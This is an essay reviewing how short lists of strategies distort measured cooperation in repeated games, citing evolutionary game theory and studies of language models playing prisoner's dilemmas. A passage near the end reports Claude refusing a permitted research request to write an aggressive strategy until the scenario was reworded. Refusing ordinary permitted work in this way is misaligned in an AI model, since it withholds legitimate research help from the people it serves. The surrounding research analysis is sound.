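### Cooperation that comes from the limit itself

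In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Neyman (1985) proved that limiting the complexity of strategies can sustain cooperation even when both players know which round is the last and care only about points. He measured complexity with *finite automata*, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. Always defecting needs one state, and tit-for-tat needs two.

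A machine needs more states to count rounds. To cooperate with a cooperator for nine rounds and then defect in the tenth, it needs ten states, one for each round. With fewer, it would return to an earlier state by the tenth round and repeat what it did there.

In the ten-round game, limiting the number of states a machine can have protects cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, a single defection in the middle of the match gains 2 points and then loses 3, so a single defection raises the total only in the last round. A five-state machine can score 31 points by repeating four cooperations and a defection, which makes it defect in rounds 5 and 10. A machine with four states or fewer can't score more than the 30 points it gets from cooperating throughout, so mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. The deterministic strategies that evaluators usually list need at most two states each, so a list made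 up of them imposes a limit strict enough to produce cooperation by itself.

Neyman's theorem covers much larger machines. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and each player's machine has a size limit between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff per round is within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. For k = 2 and a match of 10,000 rounds, the limits could be anywhere from 100 to 100 million states, if 10,000 rounds is enough for the theorem to apply.

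A machine with millions of states could easily count to 10,000, so the simple argument about counting no longer works. The equilibrium instead uses up the machines' states. The players choose at random among complicated patterns of mostly cooperative moves, and following the pattern leaves too few states for counting down to the end. A player who departs from the pattern triggers punishment.

According to Neyman's survey chapter, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the result holds even if only the player with the smaller machine is limited, and that limit can grow with the length of the match as long as it grows more slowly than exponentially. If both players have exponentially many states, the equilibria are again those of the unrestricted game, in which both players defect throughout.

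The theorem guarantees that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it. It also applies only to players who really have the limit, and an evaluator who writes down five strategies imposes a limit that the agents may not have outside the evaluation. A ten-round match has 2^1023 possible strategies, even counting only those that respond just to the other player's moves and never randomise.

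### Who can punish whom

A short list can also overstate cooperation by leaving out strategies that don't rely on knowing when the game ends. In a public-goods game, everyone gets an equal share of the multiplied contributions, even players who contributed nothing. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) found in *Via Freedom to Coercion* that players who pay to punish such free-riders can gain a foothold if everyone is free to stay out of the game.

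The model has four strategies: cooperators, defectors, "loners" who take a small fixed payoff instead of playing, and cooperators who punish defectors. Suppose five players can each contribute 1 point, the pot is tripled and split equally among those who play, and loners get 1 point. If everyone contributes, each player earns 2. If one defects, that player earns 2.4 and the other four earn 1.4 each. If each contributor then gives up 1 point to fine the defector 1 point, the defector gets −1.6 and the contributors get 0.4 each.

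On this list nobody can punish a cooperator, although people in experiments sometimes do. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, therefore let every player punish any combination of cooperators, defectors and loners. Three ways to play and eight ways to punish give 24 strategies. They simulated a finite population in which successful strategies spread and mutations were rare, and averaged the results over 100,000 randomly chosen sets of parameters:

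| Strategies available | Number | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 3 | 34% |
| Only cooperators punish, and only defectors | 4 | 87% |
| Anyone can punish anyone | 24 | 34% |

Without punishment, the population cycles as defectors replace cooperators, loners replace defectors, and cooperators replace loners. With the four-strategy list, punishment can stop this cycle at only one point, where punishing cooperators keep defectors out. With all 24 strategies, loners can also keep cooperators out by punishing them, and defectors can do the same to loners, so punishment protects whichever group is already established. Cooperators' resulting share, 34 per cent, is almost exactly the one third they would have if payoffs made no difference.

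Rand and Nowak also found some evidence that people use the missing strategies. They recruited participants online to play both an optional and a compulsory version of the game. Those who took the loner's payoff in the optional version contributed less in the compulsory one, and in a second experiment they punished high contributors more. Rand and Nowak call this evidence preliminary and note that other explanations are possible.

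The longest list of strategies isn't necessarily the most accurate. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) point out that the collapse of cooperation depends on loners taking part in punishment. If loners can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain, including defectors who punish cooperators. Under strong selection, these nine produce the same level of cooperation as the original four. If the game represents a group hunt, people who stayed home may not know who contributed, so they would have trouble punishing the right people. An evaluator has to decide which actions are possible in the setting being studied before deciding which strategies are missing.

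Even the nine-strategy result doesn't show that punishment is reliable in other games. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) studied a different public-goods model that allowed all possible strategies. In that model, coordinated punishment could emerge, but antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limited its stability.

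García and Traulsen (2025) similarly criticize the list of always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. These are only three of the eight strategies that consist of a first move and a fixed reply to each of the other player's two possible moves. Including all eight lowered long-run cooperation in their simulations, though only modestly.

Part of the bias is present before payoffs have any effect. Two of the three listed strategies cooperate fully with their own copies. If the population usually consisted of copies of one strategy, and each strategy was equally common over time, the average cooperation rate would be 67 per cent with the short list and 50 per cent with all eight strategies. This difference of 17 percentage points matters most when selection is weak.

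### A harmless newcomer

In the examples so far, a single missing strategy was enough to undermine cooperation. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that two new strategies can succeed together where neither would succeed alone. Axelrod had argued that reciprocal strategies such as tit-for-tat can be *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that once almost everyone uses one, natural selection keeps out any rare alternative. Boyd and Lorberbaum argued that no pure strategy (one without a random element) has this property.

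The problem can be seen with tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats and suspicious tit-for-tat. In ten-round matches without noise, the strategy in each row earns these points against the strategy in each column:

| | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats | Suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 25 | 32 | 10 |

An evaluator who tested tit-for-tat against each newcomer separately would find no threat to it. Suspicious tit-for-tat earns 25 points in a population where everyone else earns 30, so it dies out. Tit-for-two-tats earns the same as the others, so selection does not favour it.

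When tit-for-two-tats and suspicious tit-for-tat are both present, tit-for-two-tats does better than tit-for-tat because it ignores the suspicious player's first defection, while tit-for-tat retaliates and the two players then take turns defecting. Tit-for-two-tats spreads as long as mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious players. Once it makes up more than five sevenths of the population, suspicious tit-for-tat can spread too. Under replicator dynamics, tit-for-tat disappears and the population settles at about 89 per cent tit-for-two-tats and 11 per cent suspicious tit-for-tat.

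The cooperation rate in this new population is still about 98 per cent, so measuring cooperation would barely reveal the change. But the population is now vulnerable to a player that defects every other round, the tactic Tester used in Axelrod's second tournament. Starting with a defection, this player earns 40 points against tit-for-two-tats, which earns only 15. The alternating player replaces tit-for-two-tats completely and then coexists with suspicious tit-for-tat, at a cooperation rate of about 41 per cent. Tit-for-tat could spread again at that point if a mutation brought it back.

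The drift from tit-for-tat towards always cooperate, described in the previous section, works in a similar way. In both cases, a change that lowers nobody's payoff removes the protection against a later defector.

Stability against every strategy on a list is therefore weak evidence of stability in general. In a game with no known end, a search over all possible strategies might find a *best-response gap* of zero, meaning no single player could gain by switching. Even that test would miss tit-for-two-tats, because the first player to switch to it gains nothing.

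Noise changes the theoretical result. Boyd's later paper, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that when players always have some chance of making a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes help because they reveal how players respond to a defection, so strategies that otherwise behave identically earn different payoffs. Tit-for-tat doesn't meet the condition in long matches, because after a slip, a player who forgives once returns to 3 points a round, while one who keeps retaliating averages 2.5.

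### Do language models find the missing strategies?

A short list may not overstate cooperation if real agents are limited too. If no deployed agent would ever defect in the last round, leaving that strategy out does no harm. Neyman's theorem gives this argument some theoretical support, but whether it applies to language models is an empirical question.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B play ten rounds against each other and against copies of themselves. When the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, all five models cooperated throughout. When it said exactly ten, GPT-5 cooperated until the last round of every match and then defected, while the other four models never defected.

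GPT-5 thus played only the first of the missing strategies. At the usual payoffs, this earned it 32 points against each of the other models, which each earned 27. Counting each pairing once, only 6 of the 300 moves were defections, so reporting just the overall cooperation rate of 98 per cent would have hidden the one behaviour that matters here.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found a sharper division among newer models, again mostly in games stated to last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 per cent of first rounds and more than 54 per cent of rounds up to the ninth, but in none of the last rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9 per cent of last rounds, which the study compares with 10 to 20 per cent in experiments with people.

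The Gemini result is clear evidence of end-game defection, because the models defected in the last round whatever the opponent had done. The Claude result is harder to interpret because Claude Opus 4.6's opponents included fixed strategies that defect, such as always defect. Its cooperation rate fell from nearly 100 per cent in the first round to 57 per cent in the last, but a model that retaliates against defectors would show a decline even if it ignored the ending. Claude's last-round moves against opponents that had cooperated in round 9 would distinguish end-game defection from retaliation.

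Smaller models seem more limited. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), an instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had an uncertain ending than when it had a known one. But it didn't defect specifically in the last round, and the study concludes that it had associated finite games with less cooperation, without working backwards from the end. The study's even smaller models responded the same way to both endings.

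Some models also appear to reduce cooperation gradually. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied Gemini agents that repeatedly chose how much to produce or how much to bid for a shared resource. They used the agents' moves and stated reasoning to derive a formula in which the weight on other players' payoffs shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds left, which they attribute to explicit backward induction. This is weaker evidence than a count of defections in each round, because the formula is a fitted description and some of the prompts coached the agents in how to cooperate.

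A test that hides when the match will end can't settle whether a short list of strategies overstates cooperation. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of moves throughout a fifteen-round match, but the prompt didn't give its length. The paper's first version compared these figures with the prediction for players who know when the match ends. The second version corrected this, because players who don't know which round is the last have no reason to defect in it.

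A model that doesn't exploit the ending may still be able to. Pal and colleagues also asked the five models for their next move after each possible outcome of the previous round, and tried adding a single sentence to the prompt. When the sentence was "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to always defect or something very close to it. All five did so when told to exploit the other agent. This shows that a cooperative default is a poor guide to what the same models will do for a user who wants to win. It doesn't show that they would discover last-round defection, because these were not ten-round matches with a known ending.

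A better test would tell the models how long the match is, use a partner that cooperates until someone defects, and report each round separately. It would also let the models play many matches and see their results. If the first defection moved from round 10 to round 9 and then to round 8, the models would be finding the missing strategies one by one. None of these studies includes such a test, and their newest models date from early 2026.

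If agents never get beyond the first step, defecting only in the last round, then leaving that strategy off the list overstates cooperation by just 10 percentage points in a ten-round match and 1 point in a hundred-round one. But a developer can write the later steps into a prompt, and agents can learn them by trial and error in training that rewards high scores. The last-round defector, at least, belongs on any list for matches with a known ending, because models from OpenAI and Google already play that way.

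## When does a short list of strategies understate cooperation?

A short list understates cooperation when it leaves out strategies that protect or restore it. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, repairs cooperation after a mistaken defection. Other strategies restart cooperation after it has collapsed, or use signals to decide which agents to trust.

### Eight ways to use a promise

Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, modelled *cheap talk*, which is free, non-binding communication. Two players meet once. Each either signals that it intends to cooperate or stays silent, sees what the other did, and then cooperates or defects in a donation game. Unlike the contracts discussed in a later section, the signal does not change the payoffs.

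A strategy without random elements is defined by whether it signals, whether it cooperates with a player who signals, and whether it cooperates with one who stays silent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies. Letting cooperation also depend on a player's own signal would add nothing, because each strategy already fixes that signal. The 2025 model included only four of the eight, "to reduce complexity". *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) adds the other four.

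| Signals? | With a player who signals | With a silent player | Name | In the four-strategy model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Cooperates | Cooperates | Unconditional cooperator | Yes |
| Yes | Cooperates | Defects | Conditional cooperator | Yes |
| Yes | Defects | Defects | Strategic defector | Yes |
| No | Defects | Defects | Unconditional defector | Yes |
| No | Defects | Cooperates | Suspicious cooperator | No |
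| Yes | Defects | Cooperates | – | No |
| No | Cooperates | Defects | – | No |
| No | Cooperates | Cooperates | – | No |

Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point, and mutual defection gives each 0. When only one player defects, the defector gets 1 + r and the cooperator loses r. The number r is the *dilemma strength*, and it equals c/(b − c), where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player. Every strategy except unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection also incurs a *reasoning cost* in each meeting for thinking strategically. This assumption is debatable, because the cost also applies to strategic defectors and to silent players who always cooperate, even though they ignore the other player's signal.

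Song and colleagues placed 40,000 players on a square grid, where each played its four neighbours and tended to copy those who earned more. Cooperation stayed high up to a dilemma strength of about 0.3 with all eight strategies, but only up to about 0.15 with the original four. This means the benefit of cooperating had to be at least 4.3 times its cost with the full list and 7.7 times its cost with the short one. Both limits apply when the reasoning cost is low. With either list, high cooperation ended at a reasoning cost of roughly 0.25.

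### A cooperator that distrusts promises

The suspicious cooperator defects against any agent that promises to cooperate and cooperates with any that doesn't. Two suspicious cooperators cooperate with each other because neither makes that promise, but each exploits unconditional cooperators.

Song and colleagues found a cycle in which unconditional cooperators give way to suspicious cooperators, then to unconditional defectors, then to conditional cooperators, and finally to unconditional cooperators again. The payoffs show how each step can begin. The table uses a dilemma strength of 0.02 and a reasoning cost of 0.06, the values at which they observed the cycle. Each player's payoff is the sum of its points from its four neighbours.

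| Newcomer | Surrounded by | Newcomer's points | Points of each player next to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suspicious cooperator | Unconditional cooperators | 3.84 | 2.98 |
| One unconditional defector | Suspicious cooperators | 4.08 | 2.74 |
| Two adjacent conditional cooperators | Unconditional defectors | 0.76 each | 0 |
| One unconditional cooperator | Conditional cooperators | 4.00 | 3.76 |

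A lone conditional cooperator among defectors would earn −0.24, so this step needs two of them. The two recognise each other by their signals and cooperate, and against the silent defectors around them they lose only the reasoning cost. Unconditional cooperators later replace them because they don't incur that cost.

The short list has no suspicious cooperators to replace unconditional ones, but unconditional defectors, who earn nothing from each other, can still replace unconditional cooperators directly. Suspicious cooperators add a phase in which neighbours continue to cooperate, which probably explains part of the difference between the two lists. The size of that part is unclear because Song and colleagues added four strategies at once. A run with the original four plus the suspicious cooperator would isolate its effect. Song and colleagues' mathematical analysis of very weak selection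 can't, since it treats suspicious and conditional cooperators identically.

Other restored strategies also survived, and seven of the eight strategies coexisted when reasoning carried only a small penalty. At a dilemma strength of 0.2, these seven included one that signals and cooperates only with silent players, and one that stays silent and cooperates only with players who signal. These two always cooperate with each other but never with copies of themselves, so each would have a cooperation rate of zero in a self-play test.

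Restoring the missing strategies made a large difference only on the grid. In a well-mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone, a few conditional cooperators can't protect themselves by clustering together. Defection dominated there with either list unless payoffs had little influence on whom players copied. The choice of list mainly affected which kind of defector was most common.

Even on the grid, cooperation was low in some places with the full list. At a dilemma strength of 0.2, cooperation was fairly high at a reasoning cost of 0.02, low at 0.1 and high again at 0.18, and it collapsed above 0.25. Strategic defectors cause the low point at 0.1. Conditional cooperators displace unconditional defectors, but strategic defectors then displace the conditional cooperators by sending false signals. Unconditional defectors displace the strategic ones in turn, because they don't incur the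 reasoning cost. At 0.18, the reasoning cost is too high for strategic defectors to survive. The short list also includes all the strategies in this cycle.

The model assumes that signals always arrive correctly. Song and colleagues also offer no evidence that people or AI agents ever play the suspicious cooperator's strategy. If no deployed agents use it, an evaluation that omits it won't understate their cooperation for that reason.

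### Restarting cooperation in a match with a known end

Adding last-round defectors to a list can unravel cooperation, as the previous section explained. But a list that already contains them can still understate cooperation, as Lindgren and Verendel (2013) showed in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Their simple list for a ten-round match has eleven strategies: always defect, and ten versions of grim trigger that stop cooperating after round 1, round 2 and so on up to round 10.

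The extended list adds nine *convincers* and nine *followers*. A convincer cooperates in the first two rounds, even if the other player defects in the first. A follower defects in the first round but cooperates in the second if the other player opened with cooperation. From round 3, both behave like the grim trigger versions, and the nine versions of each differ in the round after which they defect. A follower needs a convincer to start cooperating, because an ordinary grim trigger player responds to the opening defection by defecting in every later round.

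In one of their examples, each player gets 1 point a round when both cooperate and 0.2 when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets 1.33 and the cooperator gets nothing. The table shows the points each row's strategy earns over ten rounds, using the convincer and follower that are willing to cooperate until the end.

| | Always defect | Follower | Convincer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 2 | 2 | 4.26 |
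| Follower | 2 | 2 | 10.33 |
| Convincer | 1.6 | 9 | 10 |

In a population of defectors, followers earn the same as everyone else. Selection therefore doesn't remove the followers that mutation adds, and their share can grow. Compared with a defector, a convincer earns 0.4 points less against each defector it meets but 7 points more against each follower. Once followers exceed about 5 per cent of the population, convincers do better than defectors and cooperation spreads. Strategies that defect near the end then spread too, cooperation breaks down, and the process can begin again.

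Lindgren and Verendel started both populations in full cooperation and used replicator dynamics with mutation. Cooperation unravelled with both lists. When mutation was rare, cooperation never returned with the simple list but kept returning with the extended one. They proved that, with the simple list, a population in which almost everyone plays always defect stays that way if mutation is rare enough. At a higher mutation rate, cooperation returned even with the simple list, because mutation alone supplied enough cooperators.

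They chose the added strategies carefully, because a list can create cooperative equilibria just by leaving strategies out. If a list had only always defect and the grim trigger versions that stop after rounds 5 and 10, for instance, each of the three would be an equilibrium only because the versions in between are missing. Convincers and followers create no cooperative equilibrium, so players defect throughout in every equilibrium on both lists. An evaluator who compared the lists only by their equilibria would expect no cooperation from either.

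The effect on average cooperation may be small, however. Lindgren and Verendel counted cooperation as recurring if the average payoff repeatedly rose at least 5 per cent above that of full defection, though it often rose much higher. As mutation becomes rarer, followers take longer to build up, and the share of time with substantial cooperation falls towards zero. Using the simple list can then give the wrong answer on whether cooperation returns but nearly the right long-run average. Cooperation recurs over a wider range of payoffs in longer matches, but for some payoffs a population that starts close enough to full defection stays there even with the extended list.

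### Hand-picked strategies

Researchers often restrict the list of strategies to keep the mathematics tractable, as *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes. García and Traulsen (2025) argue that this is risky because the choice of strategies can determine a model's result, and they propose three principles for choosing strategies.

Researchers should first include all strategies of equal complexity. If one strategy on the list responds to the other player's last move, the list should include every strategy that does so. Researchers should also specify who can observe what and which actions are possible, as in the group hunt, where people who stayed at home can't tell who contributed. Finally, they should base the model's assumptions on well-established findings about behaviour.

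García and Traulsen defend complete lists against the objection that they contain strategies nobody plays. They argue that researchers can't know in advance which strategies are irrelevant, since even rare ones, such as followers, can open a path into or out of cooperation. They accept short lists but want researchers to check the results against a fuller one. In a population model, selection can then determine which strategies matter. This last point doesn't apply to an opponent panel, where nothing removes irrelevant opponents and each one affects the average score.

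A short list can understate cooperation even when it has a fair balance of cooperative and uncooperative strategies. Half of the strategies in the four-strategy cheap-talk list cooperate with their own copies, the same share as in the full list of eight, yet the shorter list still understated cooperation on the grid.

García and Traulsen expect methods from AI to help, because a learning agent's possible strategies depend on what it can observe and do rather than on which ones a researcher selects. But choosing what the agent can observe still restricts its strategies, as it did for Wolfe and Plotkin's learners.

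### Punishment that everyone can see

In a 2019 study of coordinated punishment, García and Traulsen found that adding strategies could lower cooperation in one version of a model and support a great deal of it in another. In the model, groups of five can play a public-goods game, and anyone can sit out for a fixed payoff of 1 point. Each player who takes part can contribute 1 point, which is tripled and divided among the other players. Before the game, players choose whether to support an institution that fines non-contributors, one that fines contributors, both or neither. Players give up 0.7 points for each institution they support, and each supporter adds 1.5 points to that institution's fine.

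If players can't see which institutions exist, there are nine strategies: four choices of support combined with contributing or not, plus sitting out. An earlier model used only four of these and left out the institution that fines contributors. Adding the other five lowered cooperation by about 6 percentage points, so the short list had overstated cooperation in this case.

When players can see which institutions exist, they can decide separately whether to contribute in each of four cases: neither institution exists, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. These decisions give 16 combinations. Combined with the four choices of which institutions to support, they make 64 strategies, and the option to sit out makes 65. With this list, the population spent most of its time in a stable mix of supporters of the institution that fines non-contributors and opportunists who support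 nothing and contribute only if that institution exists.

A short calculation gives the proportions. If everyone in the group contributes, each player receives 3 points and pays 1. A supporter pays another 0.7 and so earns 1.3. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the other four players is a supporter, and otherwise nothing. If x is the share of opportunists, the two types do equally well when

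2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3, which gives x ≈ 0.77

So 23 per cent of players support the institution. A group of five has a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.77⁵) of containing at least one supporter, and in those groups everyone contributes. With hidden institutions and nine strategies, 46 per cent of the population sat out, so fewer than 54 per cent can have cooperated.

Going from nine strategies to 65 changes what players can see as well as what they can do. An evaluator should therefore prefer the longer list only if agents in the real setting can observe the institutions before they act. Even then, most of the 65 strategies are unnecessary. García and Traulsen removed the strategies whose players support an institution that would punish them, and got the same stable mixes with the remaining 21. These included the opportunists, which were the important ones to keep.

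### Can the direction of the error be predicted?

No general rule links a longer list of strategies to more cooperation or to less, so an evaluator can't tell from a list's shortness alone whether the cooperation rate measured with it is too high or too low.

García and Traulsen describe models in which players decide whom to help by reputation. If everyone judges others by one fixed norm that favours cooperation, players choose among four rules for acting on reputations, and cooperation does well. If players can also choose among 16 norms for judging others, there are 64 strategies, and cooperation collapses. Players who act alike but judge differently earn the same payoffs, so the norms that support cooperation can disappear through random drift.

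In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, populations limited to the 16 deterministic strategies that look back one round fell short of the maximum payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, while populations with the 65,536 that look back two rounds reached it. In the donation game, that means almost full cooperation. Strategies that look back one round also reached the maximum when they could cooperate with any probability. But these results come from populations of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1 per cent. With 100 players and rare mutation, many prisoner's dilemmas stayed at low payoffs even with probabilistic strategies that look back two rounds.

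It is more informative to ask what an added strategy does to the periods of cooperation and defection. If a population switches between the two, its long-run cooperation rate is roughly

average length of cooperative periods ÷ (average length of cooperative periods + average length of defecting periods)

Convincers raise cooperation by ending periods of defection. Adding always-cooperate players to a population of tit-for-tat players tends to shorten periods of cooperation, because they give returning defectors someone to exploit. Adding a strategy that shortens both kinds of period could raise or lower average cooperation.

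*Simple evolution* measured how long periods of cooperation and defection lasted in the donation game at different mutation rates. Up to a point, more mutation shortened the periods of defection in populations of 100, 500 and 1,000, because it supplied strategies similar to tit-for-tat sooner. It also shortened the periods of cooperation in the population of 100. In the larger populations, those periods stayed about as long or became longer, apparently because a varied community drifts more slowly towards unconditional cooperation. This suggests that the same extra variety can help cooperation in a large population and undermine it in a small one, although more mutation isn't the same as a longer list of strategies.

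Noise and population structure can also change the effect of adding strategies. On the networks Sun and colleagues studied, adding strategies that also respond to their own last move made cooperation easier at low error rates and harder at high ones. Adding the four strategies missing from the cheap-talk model mattered far more on a grid than in a well-mixed population.

LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026) offer a partial guarantee for repeated games in *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*. They call a set of strategies *payoff-complete* if any outside strategy playing against a member of the set could be replaced by another member without changing either player's payoff. The set of all strategies that depend only on the previous round, including probabilistic ones, has this property. A strategy with a longer memory therefore can't produce payoffs against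 a member of this set that another member couldn't.

The guarantee doesn't cover games between two outsiders, which may do much better with each other. *Simple evolution* found such a case in the snowdrift game, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In many versions of that game, two players earn the most by taking turns cooperating. Populations limited to strategies based on only the previous round often stayed below the maximum payoff, while strategies based on the previous two rounds reached it. Even a payoff-complete list can therefore understate how well agents with longer memories would do together.

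## Does committing to a fixed strategy change how cooperative an agent looks?

Most of the language models described so far chose one move at a time. An evaluator can instead ask a model for a complete strategy before the match and have a program carry it out, or write a strategy into the model's instructions. In principle the method shouldn't matter, because an agent that knew its own strategy and stuck to it would make the same moves either way.

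In practice, playing live and writing a strategy in advance can give different results. A live player only has to respond to situations that arise in the match, while an agent that writes a strategy must decide beforehand how to answer a defection that may never happen. Live players can also misread the history, as Das and Dube's model did when it mistook tit-for-tat for always defect. A program that copies the other player's last move doesn't make that mistake, but it can't switch to a different strategy during the match.

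### Models that write their strategies in advance

Richard Willis, Yali Du, Joel Leibo and Michael Luck had two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, they explain that models choosing move by move often miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. Users can also inspect and test written strategies before deployment.

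The researchers told each model to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and called this the strategy's *attitude*. They collected 25 strategies in ordinary English for each attitude, and GPT-4o translated all of them, including Claude's, into Python. If the code had a bug, the researchers fixed it when the intention was clear and otherwise asked for a new strategy.

The strategies came from three styles of prompt. The plain prompt described the game directly. The self-critique prompt had the model criticise and rewrite its first draft. The story prompt disguised the game as a situation such as a negotiation over trade protocols. With two models and three attitudes, this produced 450 strategies.

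Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs, and some had 10 per cent noise. The table shows how often GPT-4o's strategies cooperated with each other with the plain prompt and no noise.

| Strategy's attitude | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| Neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% |

The neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Both usually opened with cooperation and then played roughly like tit-for-tat, though they were more forgiving. Against aggressive strategies, which cooperated in 28 per cent of rounds, the neutral ones cooperated in 42 per cent. Tit-for-tat can cooperate at most once more than its opponent per match.

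*Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025) is a shorter account of the same experiment. It interprets the similarity as a cooperative bias in GPT-4o and suggests that the bias may come from training meant to align the model with human values. The longer paper also considers whether the models have trouble telling the two attitudes apart.

A third explanation is that tit-for-tat is famous, and a model that knows about Axelrod's tournaments might write something like it to score well. Willis and his co-authors noticed that even with the story prompt, the models seemed to recognise the game's structure and fall back on strategies from game theory. Asking for strategies for very short matches, where tit-for-tat is a poor choice, would help distinguish this explanation from a cooperative bias.

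Claude's aggressive strategies defected more than GPT-4o's but gained less from it. With the plain prompt, they cooperated in 15 to 21 per cent of rounds, depending on the opponent's attitude. They averaged 1.42 points a round against Claude's cooperative strategies, which averaged 1.41. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points against its cooperative ones, which averaged 1.55.

Claude also frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy for one of the stories, in which academic researchers could hide their findings from a colleague. The experimenters needed a full set of strategies, so they sensibly changed the setting to commercial engineering, and the refusals stopped. But the refusals may be better evidence of Claude's disposition than the aggressive strategies it wrote afterwards, and they don't appear in any of the cooperation rates.

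Noise lowered the payoffs of Claude's strategies far more than those of GPT-4o's. With the plain prompt, the average payoff between two cooperative strategies fell from 2.99 to 2.07 points for Claude and from 3.00 to 2.62 for GPT-4o. Claude's cooperative strategies did worse than plain tit-for-tat, since two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points in a long match with this much noise. Two generous tit-for-tat players that forgive a third of defections average 2.74.

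One possible reason is that Claude's strategies, unlike GPT-4o's, often compared their own total score with the opponent's. A player that retaliates whenever it falls behind will also retaliate after accidents. The story prompt largely solved the problem. With it, Claude's cooperative strategies averaged 2.51 points with noise and 2.64 without. An evaluator who used only the plain prompt would have concluded that Claude was bad at sustaining cooperation under noise, even though its strategies handled noise much better when the task was described differently.

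### Which attitude takes over?

Willis and colleagues tested which attitudes would spread under competition by putting 12 players into a Moran process, in which high scorers are more likely to be copied. Each player had a fixed attitude, and for each match it drew a new strategy at random from the 25 with that attitude. Each run continued until all the players had the same attitude. The researchers did 100 runs for each condition, starting with either four players of each attitude or eight aggressive players and two of each other attitude.

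The table gives the share of runs that ended with only aggressive players. The last row shows the expected share if payoffs made no difference.

| Model and prompt | Balanced start, no noise | Balanced start, 10% noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, self-critique | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
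| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

With the story prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive players took over in 13 per cent of runs from the balanced start and 35 per cent from the aggressive one. Noise raised these figures to 23 and 60 per cent.

Aggression was usually at a disadvantage, but the result depended heavily on the starting mix. GPT-4o with the plain prompt shows why. An aggressive strategy earned 1.81 points a round against another aggressive one, while a cooperative or neutral strategy earned only 1.55 against it. When eight of the 12 players are aggressive, all three attitudes average about 1.94 points. Aggressive players do better than the rest if there are more than eight of them and worse if there are fewer. The aggressive-majority start happened to sit exactly at this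 tipping point, so a result of 66 per cent, almost the same as chance, is what one would expect. (The published shares for this condition add up to 102 per cent, so at least one of them is slightly off.)

Noise increased the share of aggressive endings in nine of these ten comparisons. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because a player can't tell whether a defection was deliberate. But with the plain and self-critique prompts, aggressive strategies earned less than the other two attitudes in noisy matches, whoever the opponent was. A simpler explanation is that noise made the payoffs more alike and left more to chance, which pulls the results towards 33 and 67 per cent. The results for Claude with self-critique fit this well. All three attitudes earned between 1.95 and 2.24 points in noisy matches, and aggressive players took over in 37 and 60 per cent of runs.

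With 100 runs per condition, sampling error is also considerable: about ±7 points for a result of 16 per cent and ±10 for 59 per cent. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o's results changed under noise from 14 to 16 per cent and from 66 to 59, and both changes could be due to chance.

If aggressive strategies dominate at the end, that doesn't necessarily mean cooperation has collapsed, because "aggressive" refers to the prompt. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other in 30 per cent of moves. After self-critique, they earned 2.20 points a round from each other, which is possible only if they cooperated in 40 to 60 per cent of moves. Self-critique did make the aggressive strategies more competitive, as Willis and colleagues worry it does, but mainly by making them play less aggressively.

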